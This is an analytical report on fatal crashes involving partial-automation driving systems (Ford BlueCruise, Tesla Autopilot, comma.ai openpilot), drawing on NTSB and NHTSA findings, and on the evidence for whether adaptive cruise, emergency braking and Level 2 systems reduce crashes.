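| Safeguard | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| ACC | Did not slow, under the 65 mph rule | Did not slow, under the same rule, and had no stopped vehicle in its data until 0.4 s before impact |
| Driver | Looking mostly at the centre screen | Impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone |
| Driver monitor | Gave two alerts, then rated short looks at the road as attention | Gave one alert, then mistook looking at a phone for looking at the road |
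| FCW | No warning that the driver recalled | Requested a warning too late to help |
| AEB | On, but requested no braking, for reasons the car did not save | On, but with too little confidence to brake |

The drivers' failures had separate causes from the sensing failures, since looking at a centre screen does not affect whether a radar detects a car. But both drivers had let the car do the driving, and the NTSB attributes their inattention partly to overreliance on it. AEB and ACC had more in common with each other, including their sensors.

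In the NTSB's view, at 45 mph the Philadelphia car's FCW and AEB would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the severity of the crash. The Mach-E had done well in track tests at about that speed. This view assumes that the sensors would also have detected the Elantra from farther away, relative to the car's speed, than they did that night. If they had still detected it only within 49 feet, full braking at 1 g after a 0.2-second delay would have reduced the impact speed only to about 31 mph, though that might have saved lives.

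### Probable causes, and Ford's reply

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was that the Ford's driver was distracted and did not respond. It attributes the distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise and disengagement from driving. It also found that the crash occurred partly because Ford's system, including AEB, could not detect and respond to the Honda, and partly because of the Honda's position in the lane, which may have resulted from its driver's drinking.

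For the Philadelphia crash, the board again gave the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause, this time because she was impaired by alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distracted, probably by a phone. It listed as contributing factors her speed and the way Ford had connected BlueCruise to its speed-limiting function, which let her drive that fast. It did not list AEB, although the Philadelphia data contain much clearer evidence of AEB's failure than the data from the other crash. The board may have reasoned that AEB would have had a fair chance of working at the legal speed.

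Ford replied that no defect was found, which is compatible with nearly all of the NTSB's findings. Investigators found no mechanical fault in either car, ACC followed a rule that Ford had chosen, and AEB faced conditions that Ford says are beyond the whole industry's sensors. But a car can work as designed and still have limits that its driver does not know about. The NTSB criticizes the design, calling several of Ford's choices "implementation deficiencies".

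### Keeping AEB on and capping speed

The Mach-E's Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control reads speed-limit signs, checks them against a map and adjusts the car's set speed. BlueCruise works without this function, and even with the function on, drivers can choose to travel up to 20 mph above the limit.

The NTSB infers that the Philadelphia driver did not have the function on, because 72 mph is more than 20 mph above the 45 mph limit. This is reasonable but not certain, because the car's map still gave the limit as 55 mph, which would allow up to 75 mph. The function gives priority to signs that the camera has read, and the 45 mph signs were clearly visible, but the car saved no record of whether the camera had read them or whether the function was on. Even with the function on and working properly, the driver could have set a speed of 65 mph.

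The NTSB does not consider leaving that choice to drivers an effective safety strategy, because they would have to weigh the risk of speeding against sensor limits they are unlikely to understand. The board also objects that BlueCruise did not adapt to the roadworks, when it could have lowered its maximum speed or alerted an inattentive driver sooner. A lower speed limit alone made no difference to hands-free driving, provided the lanes stayed open and wide enough.

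The board therefore asked Ford to give new vehicles speed tolerances that discourage excessive speeding and account for traffic, the road and what the system can handle, but it did not specify a figure. It also asked Ford to keep AEB on whenever BlueCruise is running.

Neither change would have made much difference in San Antonio, where AEB was already on and the car was less than 5 mph over the limit. In Philadelphia, a tight speed tolerance could have changed the outcome. The board's wider call for federal guidelines on maximum speeds is relevant to both crashes. Interpreted strictly, it would rule out hands-free driving at 75 mph at night in a car whose AEB cannot be expected to brake for a stopped vehicle in those conditions. Carmakers would resist that because they sell these systems for long motorway journeys.

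The NTSB also credited Ford for limiting hands-free BlueCruise to motorways the company has mapped and approved, and for using a camera to monitor the driver. The board had asked other carmakers for such restrictions and monitoring after earlier crashes.

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks afterwards, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month afterwards, from the NTSB. The board also asked NHTSA to require new Level 2 cars to report serious crashes to their manufacturers and to record whether the automation was available, what alerts it gave and whether any of its systems had a fault. Like all NTSB recommendations, these are not binding.

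### The Tesla crashes of 2016 to 2019

The NTSB had been investigating Level 2 crashes since 2016, and before the Ford cases all of them involved Tesla's Autopilot:

| Crash | What the car hit | Speed at impact | FCW and AEB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida, May 2016 | A lorry's trailer crossing the road | 74 mph | Neither acted |
| Culver City, California, January 2018 | A parked fire engine | 31 mph | Warning half a second before impact, no braking |
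| Mountain View, California, March 2018 | The end of a concrete barrier | 71 mph | Neither acted |
| Delray Beach, Florida, March 2019 | A lorry's trailer crossing the road | 69 mph | Neither acted |

The Tesla drivers died in all of these crashes except the one in Culver City, where nobody was hurt. In each case, the probable cause included the driver's inattention and overreliance on the automation. The Mountain View driver had been playing a game on his phone.

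The Culver City crash most closely matches the cut-out described earlier. The Tesla was following another vehicle at about 21 mph in heavy traffic. When that vehicle changed lanes, ACC accelerated the Tesla towards its set speed, and it hit the fire engine ahead. In the Mountain View crash, the car also accelerated before impact, after it had steered out of its lane and no longer had a vehicle to follow.

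In the trailer crashes, a lorry was crossing the road with its side to the car's sensors, and Tesla's emergency braking at the time was not designed to respond to crossing traffic. The Delray Beach crash happened nearly three years after the one in Williston and was almost identical. The Delray Beach driver had switched Autopilot on only about 10 seconds before the crash, so hours of monotonous driving cannot explain every lapse in attention.

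After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked six carmakers to find a better way to check the driver's attention than measuring torque on the steering wheel. The board judges that five have responded acceptably and one has not.

### NHTSA's Autopilot investigation

NHTSA opened a defect investigation in August 2021, after a series of crashes into emergency vehicles, starting with one in Culver City. Fortune (2021) reported that the agency had by then sent teams to 31 crashes involving partial automation since June 2016. Autopilot was involved in 25 of them, and those 25 crashes killed ten people.

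By the time the agency upgraded the case in June 2022, it had studied 16 crashes at emergency scenes and roadworks. In the crashes with video, the scene had been visible for an average of 8 seconds before impact. In the 11 crashes with detailed data, the drivers took no evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact. Many drivers had failed to act despite warnings from the car, according to Fortune (2022).

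The emergency systems performed better in these crashes than in the Ford crashes. FCW sounded just before most of the 16 impacts, and AEB intervened in about half. AEB can therefore detect a stopped vehicle but still brake too late to avoid hitting it.

NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle, killing 14 people and injuring 49, according to *Tesla autopilot fsd nhtsa investigation report crash death*. The agency found that the hazard was visible for at least 5 seconds in 59 crashes, and for at least 10 seconds in 19 of those. At 75 mph, an attentive driver can stop within 5 seconds, with about a second to spare.

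These figures are good evidence that the drivers usually had enough time to respond. They can't show how often drivers using Autopilot fail to notice a hazard, because they cover only crashes.

NHTSA blamed a mismatch between the confidence Autopilot gave drivers and the weak checks on their attention. Quartz reports that the agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse appeared to play a role. Foreseeability matters in law and engineering because a manufacturer can design against misuse it can predict.

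Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023, although it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. Its remedy was a software update with more prominent alerts and further checks on the driver. When NHTSA closed the main case, it opened another to find out whether the update worked. It cited its own preliminary test results and crashes in cars that had received the update. It also pointed out that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

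### openpilot crashes into stopped vehicles

On 21 September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation (PE26007) of comma.ai, whose openpilot software was tested in the simulations described earlier. The investigation covers about 30,000 devices. Owners buy the device from comma and install it themselves, and openpilot takes over ACC and lane centering from the carmaker's system. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, describes five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles in the car's own lane, two of which were fatal.

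NHTSA has confirmed that comma's system was on or engaged during more than one of the crashes. The agency's early view is that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles". This could mean either that the system failed to detect the vehicles or that it detected them but did not brake hard enough.

The best-documented crash happened in February 2026 in Ascension Parish, Louisiana. A 2022 Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its emergency lights on, and two passengers in the back of the Toyota died. In its report to NHTSA, comma says its driver-assistance device appears to have been running third-party software. Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (2026) identifies the software as FrogPilot, a modified version of openpilot.

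Anyone can alter openpilot because comma publishes its code, and this complicates the question of blame. If the fault lies in code that FrogPilot's developers changed, comma can reasonably say that it did not write the software that failed. The distinction between openpilot and FrogPilot matters much less if FrogPilot inherited the weakness from openpilot. NHTSA still has to work out which hardware and software each car was running.

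The company's website supports the second possibility but does not prove it. Comma warns there that stationary vehicles in the lane can affect its ACC's performance and that the system has built-in limits on hard braking. Infobae reports that comma requires drivers to be ready to take over at all times and fits the device with a camera that checks for distraction and drowsiness. NHTSA quotes comma's marketing, which promises "hands free driving for the car you already have". The company did not respond to requests for comment on the investigation.

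Nobody has publicly established whether the cars' own AEB was active in these crashes, and only some models keep their factory AEB with openpilot installed. If AEB was active but did nothing, the crashes resemble the Ford ones. If installing openpilot had disabled it, the owner had removed a safeguard, perhaps without realising.

The case is still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation. The newest investigations NHTSA lists, opened between 23 October and 19 November 2026, do not include an upgrade of this case.

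### Key Largo: when the driver overrides the car

The drivers in the crashes described so far did nothing, but in a crash near Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019, the driver overrode ACC's braking. George McGee was using Autopilot in a Tesla Model S when he dropped his phone, and he reached down for it with his foot on the accelerator. The car ran through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

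The case looks simple under the SAE definitions, because a Level 2 driver is responsible for responding to hazards and McGee had also taken control of the speed. Tesla argued similarly when Angulo and the Benavides family sued. It blamed McGee for speeding, not looking at the road and overriding the system, and said that no car made in 2019 or since would have prevented the crash.

The plaintiffs did not deny that McGee was at fault, and he accepted some of the blame himself. They argued that he had felt able to look away because Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, did too little to keep them attentive, and promoted it in terms that encouraged too much trust. McGee testified that he had expected the car to brake if something was in front of it.

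In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami accepted both accounts in part, assigning 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

The jury's percentages assign blame and do not measure what caused the crash, and another jury could weigh the same facts differently. Still, the verdict undermines the idea that an override transfers all responsibility to the driver. McGee pressed the accelerator while looking for a phone, and the car could not distinguish that from a deliberate override.

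The Ford drivers never touched the pedals, so a manufacturer in Ford's position could not use Tesla's argument about the accelerator. It could answer some of the plaintiffs' other complaints better than Tesla could, because hands-free BlueCruise runs only on approved motorways and uses a camera to monitor the driver. A court would have to decide whether that monitoring is adequate when a glance of a fifth of a second counts as looking at the road.

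## Whether supervised automation reduces crashes

Crash investigations cannot show how often supervision works, because they leave out every time a driver avoided a crash by braking for a car that ACC had missed. If, hypothetically, drivers using one system caught 999 of every 1,000 misses and drivers using another caught 900, the crash files for both systems would look alike, because every file describes a driver who did not act in time. The files also leave out any crash that Level 2 prevented, for instance by keeping a drowsy driver's car in its lane.

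Judging the systems requires other evidence about how many misses drivers correct in everyday driving and how many crashes happen per mile with and without the automation.

### How often drivers correct ACC

Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, lent Porsche employees in south-western Germany a car for a week of commuting. The drivers recorded a spoken explanation each time they overrode the system. Seventeen of the 26 participants produced usable data, covering 165 drives, 4,334 km (about 2,700 miles) and 93 hours. They intervened 3,335 times, or once every 1.7 minutes. The figures below give each driver equal weight:

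| Reason for intervening | Share |
|---|---|
| Personal preference, such as a higher speed | 53.7% |
| Traffic the system does not handle, such as red lights | 27.7% |
| Incorrect ACC sensing | 7.0% |
| Wrong speed limit or map data | 5.3% |
| Accidental, unknown or other | 6.0% |

Of the sensing corrections, 46.6% involved a vehicle that ACC had not detected. In another 24.0%, ACC was still responding to a vehicle that no longer mattered, such as one that had turned off the road. In 22.3%, it had picked the wrong target, such as a car parked at the roadside, and in 7.2%, it had lost a vehicle too early.

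The drivers corrected ACC's sensing 207 times, or for roughly one undetected vehicle an hour and one every 28 miles. At that rate, someone who drove 10,000 miles a year with ACC on would encounter about 350 undetected vehicles. Hitting just one in 1,000 would mean a crash about every three years from this cause alone. Drivers do not crash that often, so either they catch nearly all of these misses or the car would have responded to many of the vehicles on its own, though late.

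The study is good evidence that drivers can supervise the system, but in favourable conditions. The system controlled only speed, so it was Level 1 and the drivers were still steering. They knew the system and the route, and they had agreed to comment on its mistakes. Only 14.3% of the distance was on motorways. The study also counted interventions, so it leaves out sensing errors that the drivers never noticed.

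Earlier researchers extracted 739 takeovers from recordings of Tesla and Cadillac drivers using Level 2, but they had to infer the reasons for the takeovers from the data. Schwager and colleagues call for studies like their own at Level 2.

### What emergency braking prevents

The crash-rate evidence for AEB is much stronger. Most of it comes from police reports, which do not record how far each car travels. Researchers get round this by using crashes in which someone else hits the car from behind. A car's own AEB should have little effect on those, so they serve as a rough measure of how much it is on the road. The calculation, called quasi-induced exposure, is

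reduction = 1 − (striking crashes ÷ struck crashes, with AEB) ÷ (striking crashes ÷ struck crashes, without AEB)

If cars with AEB hit other vehicles 50 times for every 100 times they are hit, and cars without AEB hit other vehicles 100 times for every 100 times they are hit, the estimated reduction in crashes where the car hits another vehicle is 50%. This method would overstate the benefit if AEB's sudden braking made a car more likely to be hit from behind.

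The largest estimate comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which NHTSA and carmakers pool their data. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states. Every car with AEB also had FCW, so the results cover the two together:

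| Crashes in which the car hit another from behind | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49.1% | 48.5–49.7% |
| With moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8–56.8% |
| With serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 36.2–46.9% |

The reduction in all such crashes grew from 45.5% for model years 2015–2017 to 51.6% for model years 2021–2023. UMTRI (2026), the University of Michigan's transport research institute, found a similar 57% reduction in injury crashes for General Motors (GM) cars from 2020–2024.

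The smaller reduction in the worst crashes is consistent with tests suggesting that AEB works less well at high speed. PARTS offers speed and driver impairment as possible reasons. The estimate for the worst crashes is also less certain because they are the least common. AEB was less effective in the dark than in daylight.

PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (August 2026) found that cars with AEB were the striking vehicle in crashes more often than expected on curves, on ice and snow, and when driven by older drivers. The study does not measure effectiveness directly, but its result for older drivers agrees with earlier PARTS estimates, in which the crash reduction from AEB fell from 52.3% for drivers under 25 to 35.3% for those aged 75 and over.

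The 49% covers all rear-end crashes, at every speed and mostly on ordinary roads, including many in which the sensors had a clear view and only the driver was at fault. It is therefore not the chance that AEB will catch a vehicle that both ACC and the driver have missed. When ACC has already failed to detect a car, AEB is more likely than usual to fail too, because it uses the same sensors. However, the PARTS figures include cars whose owners had switched AEB off, so they understate how effective AEB is when it is on.

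### Nissans and BMWs with and without Level 2

If Level 2 makes driving safer, cars that have it should crash less than otherwise similar cars with AEB alone. In *Convenience or safety system?*, Cicchino (2024) tested this for IIHS on Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMW and Mini cars from 2013 to 2017. She used police reports from 17 states and mileage estimated from odometer readings, and adjusted for state, model year and the driver's age and sex.

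Rogues with Nissan's Level 2 system, ProPILOT Assist, crashed less than Rogues with only the matching crash avoidance features, meaning AEB for rear-end crashes and lane departure prevention for lane departures:

| Crash type | Motorways and similar roads | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 26% lower (0–45%) | 43% lower (20–59%) |
| Lane departure | 25% lower (0–44%) | 31% lower (7–49%) |

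The first column shows a modest difference in favor of Level 2, but something else about these cars or their owners probably explains much of it. The difference was at least as large on slow roads, where drivers rarely use the system and where its lane centering works only behind another vehicle. Better headlights may be part of the explanation. The gap in motorway lane departures was widest in the dark, and IIHS (2024) reports that Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have the better of two headlight packages. Owners who chose to pay for the system may also drive differently.

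The slow-road comparison is itself weak because Cicchino knew how far the cars travelled in total but not on which roads. If owners with ProPILOT Assist did more of their driving on motorways, they would have had fewer crashes on slow roads simply because they drove there less, and their motorway record would be better than it looks. The study is therefore not good evidence that Level 2 caused the difference, but it does not prove that Level 2 had no effect.

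BMWs with Level 2 had 11% fewer motorway lane departures than those with lane departure prevention alone, but the difference could be due to chance. Cicchino did not compare their rear-end crashes because BMW had fitted better AEB to the cars with ACC. That AEB used a camera as well as radar, and on some models it worked at all speeds instead of only up to 35 mph. Such differences bear on many conclusions about ACC. For example, a 2021 insurance study found 25% fewer claims for damage to other people's property among BMWs with ACC and AEB, against 13% for those with AEB alone. The larger reduction cannot be attributed solely to ACC because those cars also had better AEB.

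Newer insurance figures have the same problem. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports up to 39% fewer claims for cars with a bundle of features that includes both AEB and ACC, so the figure cannot separate ACC's contribution from AEB's.

Any effect of Level 2 is also hard to detect in data that show whether a car has the system but not whether the driver was using it. In one trial that Cicchino cites, Volvo drivers had Level 2 on for an average of only 8% to 20% of their motorway miles, depending on the version. A system that was on for 20% of miles would lower the overall crash rate by only 10% if it halved crashes while on, and raise it by 20% if it doubled them. The Rogue results are too imprecise to detect changes of that size reliably.

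Other studies have not settled whether Level 2 reduces crashes. A 2022 comparison of GM cars with and without Super Cruise, the company's hands-free Level 2 system, found no meaningful difference in crash risk, but it had little data. In the 2025 PARTS study, cars with lane departure warning and lane keeping assistance had 5.3% fewer single-vehicle road departures than cars with neither, and cars that also had lane centering had 4.4% fewer. Level 2 combines lane centering with adaptive cruise control, so this result is mildly discouraging, although the study lacked data on whether drivers had lane centering switched on.

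David Harkey, the president of IIHS, calls partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". That is fair for the systems IIHS studied, but they are early designs. Newer ones may do better, or they may do worse if drivers trust them more. Even a very good system could prevent only a small share of all crashes. In 2021, rear-end collisions and unintended lane departures on interstates made up 6% of police-reported crashes in the United States, and AEB and lane departure prevention already stop some crashes of these kinds.

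### How road type can make a system look safer

Manufacturers have records of when the system was on, which outside researchers lack. Tesla publishes crash rates for driving with Autopilot and for driving with only its active safety features. According to Cicchino, Goodall (2024) adjusted those rates for the amount of motorway driving and found a smaller gap between them than Tesla had reported.

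An example shows how large this effect can be. In 2021, interstates carried 26% of the miles driven in the United States but had only 10% of the crashes. Take 100 million miles and, to keep the numbers simple, 100 crashes. Suppose drivers use a Level 2 system for half their interstate miles and nowhere else, and that it has no effect on safety at all:

| | Miles | Crashes | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
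| System on | 13 million | 5 | 2.6 million |
| System off | 87 million | 95 | 0.9 million |

The system appears to make driving nearly three times as safe, even though it has no effect on crashes. Comparing only interstate miles would remove this apparent benefit, since both groups would then have one crash every 2.6 million miles.

Adjusting for road type does not always make the comparison with manual driving fair. For example, drivers use these systems less on bends, where cars are more likely to run off the road. They therefore drive some of the riskier miles manually, and any crashes on those miles are counted as manual-driving crashes.

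Comparing a carmaker's cars with the national average also distorts the result, because its cars are fairly new while the national fleet includes many old ones without AEB. AEB alone roughly halves rear-end crashes. The carmaker's customers may also differ from other drivers in age, income or where they live.

Crash rates also depend on how a crash is defined. In the PARTS data, police recorded no apparent injury in about 68% of cases and a serious or fatal injury in only 2.1%. A company that counted only its own crashes with an airbag deployment, but compared them with all police-reported crashes, would look much safer for that reason alone. It could also make its system look safer by leaving out crashes in which the driver took control a second or two before impact.

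GM has more solid figures for its crash avoidance features. GM (2026) presents these results, from UMTRI, as progress towards its goal of zero crashes. UMTRI compared GM cars with and without each feature and adjusted for the model, the driver's age, the speed limit, the light and the weather. This method deals with many of the problems above, but the 57% figure is for AEB and doesn't measure the effect of Super Cruise.

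A 2023 field study that Cicchino cites found less hard braking with Super Cruise than in manual driving under similar conditions, which may mean fewer dangerous situations. But hard braking is a poor measure of whether drivers catch sensing failures, because a driver who doesn't notice a stopped car doesn't brake at all. Neither Mach-E braked before the fatal crashes, so neither would have registered hard braking before impact.

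IIHS reported in July 2026 that Waymo's driverless cars had crash rates 68% lower than those of human drivers. This result does not settle whether supervised automation reduces crashes either, because Waymo's cars do not depend on a person in the driver's seat to notice what the sensors miss.

### What NHTSA's crash reports leave out

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required manufacturers to report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. The order covers crashes in which anyone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian was involved. The 30-second window is sensible because it includes crashes in which the driver took over at the last second.

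NHTSA's crash-reporting order can help the agency find possible defects, as intended, but its data can't be used to calculate a crash rate because they don't include the number of miles driven with the system on. The data also lack a comparison group of similar cars under manual control. A carmaker with 200 reports may have a worse system than one with 20, or its drivers may just use the system ten times as much.

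Nor do manufacturers learn of their crashes in the same way. Ford submitted 35 reports between July 2021 and December 2025, including three fatal crashes. The NTSB lists how the company found out:

| Source | Reports |
|---|---|
| The driver or the driver's representative | 16 |
| Unknown | 11 |
| Complaint to NHTSA | 2 |
| Data sent by the car | 2 |
| NTSB, social media, another developer, Ford's own testing | 1 each |

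Two reports are credited to the car's data, but one of them came from the driver, according to its description. Ford's data programmes do not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag deployment, and one of the programmes recorded nothing from the Philadelphia car on the night of the crash. Ford therefore depends largely on people contacting it, which a driver will not do if they have died or do not suspect that the automation was involved.

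A manufacturer whose cars automatically report every airbag deployment will learn of more of its crashes than one that relies on phone calls, so its cars will appear more dangerous. The NTSB found that manufacturers differed in the number and sources of their reports, and concluded that NHTSA's data are probably not comprehensive.

NHTSA amended the order in June 2025 to give manufacturers five days to report any crash it covers. They previously had only one day if the crash involved a death, a trip to hospital or a vulnerable road user. The change makes reporting easier, but it doesn't help a manufacturer discover a crash, since the five days start only when the company learns of one.

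Police reports rarely establish whether Level 2 automation was on, and IIHS found in August 2026 that police usually fail to note when a driver was using a phone. Researchers who rely on these reports may therefore be unable to tell whether a driver was attentive or texting when sensing failed.

### How to measure crashes caused by sensing errors

None of these studies isolates the crashes that matter most here, those in which ACC sensed the road incorrectly and neither the driver nor AEB compensated. Isolating them would take two kinds of study.

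A study could estimate separately how often ACC misses a vehicle, how often the driver also misses it, and how often AEB then does nothing. It would follow cars in everyday use and record what the sensors reported, where the driver was looking, and when the driver, ACC or AEB braked. It would also need an independent record of what was on the road, such as video that people review afterwards or an extra lidar on some of the cars. Otherwise, vehicles that the sensors never detected would be missing from the study too. Researchers would have to check a random sample of uneventful driving as well as the hard stops, and record the speed, light and type of road.

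Such a study would not have to be very large for common misses. To show with 95% confidence that drivers fail to catch fewer than 1 in 1,000 misses, researchers would need to observe about 3,000 and find that drivers caught them all. At the rate in the Porsche study, that would take about 3,000 hours of driving, or 100 cars used for an hour a day for a month. Stopped cars on dark motorways are far rarer, so researchers would need a much larger fleet or would have to stage the encounters on a test track.

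The other study would measure the effect on crashes. A carmaker could ask owners to volunteer, make Level 2 available to a random half, and leave AEB on for everyone. Randomisation would even out differences in drivers, headlights and roads, which the Nissan study could not do. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference in crashes, the trial would need about 640 relevant crashes across the two groups. Cicchino's comparison of motorway lane departures in Rogues used 273 crashes, only 69 of them in cars with Level 2. A company with millions of connected cars could reach 640, but it would have to withhold a feature that some owners had paid for.
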